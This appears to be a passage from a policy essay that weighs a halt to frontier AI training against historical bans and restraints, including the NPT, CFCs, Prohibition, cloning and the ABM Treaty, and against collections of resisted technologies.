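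Supporters of an AI halt often use this system as a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that law and inspection can work together to control a dangerous technology. Law and inspection can do this, but the NPT is a better guide to how the United States and China might restrain other countries than to how they might restrain themselves. The failed Baruch Plan is a closer precedent for the two countries restraining themselves.

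### The cases side by side

The table adds the slave trade and frontier AI to the six cases. The entries are rough judgements. "Producers" means those able to do the banned thing on a serious scale.

| Ban | Substitute | Producers | Visibility | Military value | Profit forgone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic slave trade | Other labour, at a higher cost | Many traders | Fairly high at sea | Low | Large | Ended after 60 years of leakage |
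| Biological weapons | Nuclear and conventional weapons | A few states | Very low | Disputed | Almost none | Most complied, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Nuclear weapons under the NPT | Protection by an ally | A few dozen states at most | Moderate | Very high | Small | Nine armed states |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Good | A few large companies | High, through air samples | Low | Small | Almost gone |
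| Alcohol in the United States | Poor | Almost anyone | Low | None | Large | Repealed after 13 years |
| Recombinant DNA experiments | Other research | A few laboratories | Low until publication | Possible | Small at the time | Safety rules after about seven months |
| Human cloning and heritable editing | Fertility treatment and embryo screening | A few specialists | Low until birth | Slight | Uncertain | Very few known breaches so far |
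| Frontier AI | Existing models, in part | A few companies | High for data centres, low for algorithms | Possibly decisive | Very large | No ban |

AI has some of the features that helped the ozone treaty, since there are few producers and their equipment is easy to see. But AI has both military and commercial value, while the six other cases mostly involved one or the other. Nuclear weapons had enormous military value but earned almost nothing, and alcohol earned a great deal but had almost no military value. Finke makes a related point in a comparison of earlier treaties. AI may threaten human survival, as nuclear and biological weapons do, and controlling it also means giving up short-term income, as environmental rules do.

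The lack of a substitute might be the easiest of these conditions to change. If existing models could do most of what customers want, customers would lose less from a halt to training, and the companies that sold those models would have a reason to support it. DuPont was in a similar position once it had replacements to sell. But AI companies and their investors expect most of their profit to come from much better models, and no one yet has a harmless product that would earn them as much.

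### Collections of technological restraint

Several researchers have looked for cases in which people decided against a useful technology. AI Impacts, which Grace runs, has collected some of them. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines a resisted temptation as a case where someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. A company that drops a machine because it might injure its own staff would not count.

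The group has investigated three cases in detail. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for what each gave up:

- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially, for example by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- Nuclear power that some countries refused to build might have saved them $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
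- Challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have saved 100,000 to 1 million lives during the Covid-19 pandemic, and $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

No treaty prohibited any of this. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa credits social norms, backed by regulators in the nuclear and medical cases. People blame regulators when something they approved causes harm, but rarely for blocking something useful, so a safety agency is hard to pressure into granting approval. An AI agency might work differently. Norms can also weaken quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

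Korzekwa's main doubt about these cases is that the people who could have acted might not have gained much. A vaccine company would not have earned trillions by ending the pandemic a month earlier. The benefits of cooler weather would go to everyone, including countries that paid nothing. AI developers expect to keep far more of the value they create, so these cases are less comparable to AI than the headline figures suggest.

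Grace's own list is longer and includes vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium. American regulators barred human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, though the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The list also includes fracking, recreational drugs and genetically modified food, which some countries accept and others don't. Grace thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume, even where nobody is trying to stop a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

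Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies being delayed, restrained or abandoned, though he says many need much more investigation. Governments and engineers gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that would scatter radioactive dust, and a 10,000-megaton bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller. Some of these were poor ideas that would have failed even without moral objections. Maas warns that AI lacks several features that helped in the past, such as a single institution that could cancel the project and a long, uncertain wait for any payoff. AI companies can sell each new model while they build the next.

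### What the collections leave out

These lists cannot show how often restraint works. A technology that escaped control usually becomes famous because people use or fear it. One that nobody built leaves few records, so historians miss most of the successes. Researchers looking for restraint have the opposite bias, because they search for promising examples and have no reason to list every ban that failed.

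To illustrate how large the effect could be with invented numbers, suppose people have seriously tried to stop 200 technologies and succeeded with 40, a success rate of 20 per cent. If the public remembers 80 per cent of the failures (128) but only 20 per cent of the successes (8), it would put the rate at about 6 per cent. A researcher who looked for successes might find 30 of them along with 10 failures, and the success rate on that list would be 75 per cent.

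Whoever compiles a collection also has to decide which cases count as attempts at restraint, and which attempts succeeded. Nuclear aircraft were heavy, expensive and dangerous to their own crews, so their cancellation may have had more to do with engineering than with restraint. An apparent success may also be only a delay. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, but another government could build new ones. The collections are therefore more useful for learning what restraint looks like than for estimating the odds of an AI halt.

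### Has anyone ever stopped a valuable technology?

The AI company Mechanize argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed most of the path of technological development. It predicts that "humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever people choose. The Cosmos Institute quotes this passage in order to dispute it.

The claim that nobody has ever stopped a useful technology is false. Governments got rid of CFCs, and several countries gave up nuclear power or never adopted it, although it worked. Defenders of the claim can answer that refrigerators now use other chemicals and that France and China kept building reactors. Their real claim is the narrower one that nobody has permanently stopped something that was very profitable for its makers, gave states a military advantage and had no good substitute.

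None of the six cases contradicts that. But there are also few failures to count, because hardly anyone has tried to stop a technology of this kind with the support of all the leading powers. Suppose there have been five serious attempts and all failed. If each had a one in three chance of success, all five would still fail about 13 per cent of the time ((2/3)^5 ≈ 0.13). Such a record would be a reason for pessimism, but it couldn't show that success is impossible.

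The American export controls on encryption in the 1990s are a clearer failure. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) says that they did not work, and that AI models whose parameters anyone can download pose the same problem. Once a program is public, anyone can easily copy it. This is evidence against trying to recall released models, but weaker evidence against limiting training, because encryption, unlike training a frontier model, needed no factory or warehouse full of special chips.

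Grace also questions whether superintelligence would be valuable. If it would probably destroy whoever built it, it is worthless to its makers, and she sees no deep economic force that would push anyone to create it. People could still build it by mistake, or because they thought the danger was exaggerated. So the claim that valuable technologies always get built doesn't settle much about superintelligence, because the two sides disagree about whether it is valuable.

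### Delay, restriction and abandonment

Supporters of a halt who want only a delay don't need a precedent for giving up a technology forever, and many technologies have been delayed. The moratorium on recombinant DNA lasted months, strep A vaccine trials stopped for about thirty years, and the taboo on geoengineering research lasted more than thirty.

Some delays also lead to further delays. Korzekwa notes that nuclear power stations at first became cheaper by a fixed proportion each time total capacity doubled, as most new technologies do. From about 1970, regulation and protests reduced construction, so engineers learned less and nuclear power stayed expensive. A halt to frontier training might slow AI in a similar way, since developers learn a lot from each large run. It might not slow the most dangerous work as much, because a laboratory can improve a model privately without selling it.

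Some agreements restrict a technology without eliminating it. The NPT left nuclear weapons in the hands of a few states, and the MIRI treaty would leave existing models in use. Restriction gets harder once a dangerous technology exists. *The Closing Window* argues that if somebody built a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would also have to monitor how people ran AI, even on small clusters of chips.

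Permanent abandonment is the rarest outcome of a ban. CFCs come close, but only because replacements were ready. Human cloning may also prove to be permanently abandoned, but less than thirty years of restraint is too short to tell.

### Cases with comparable military value

Scher and colleagues cite a 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently as a precedent for banning new weapons. They choose it because the NPT limited the spread of a weapon that already existed, while their proposed treaty would stop one from being built. Governments did act before armies used blinding lasers widely. But armies could still destroy targets with ordinary weapons or dazzle enemies temporarily, and no country expected blinding lasers to win it a war.

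Only nuclear weapons clearly had the kind of military value that some governments now expect from AI. The Soviet Union may have seen similar value in biological weapons, and it cheated on the ban. The nuclear powers kept their bombs and went on to build much bigger ones. In October 1949 a committee of American scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled them three months later, largely because he expected the Soviets to build one anyway. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet version, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity, so the race argument, that a rival will build the weapon anyway, was probably right in this case.

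A later agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, worked better. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two small sites each for shooting down incoming missiles, and the limit was soon reduced to one. Each country feared that if the other could block its missiles, it would have to build many more. The Soviets violated the treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites spotted in 1983. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and dismantled the radar. The treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

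Two rivals limited a technology with military value for thirty years, despite serious cheating. It helped that missile defences didn't work very well and that neither side could sell them to millions of customers. A country that broke the treaty also needed years to build a useful defence, and the other could see the work and respond. A secret AI project might do its damage within months, which would leave no time for a six-year argument like the one the United States had with Moscow.
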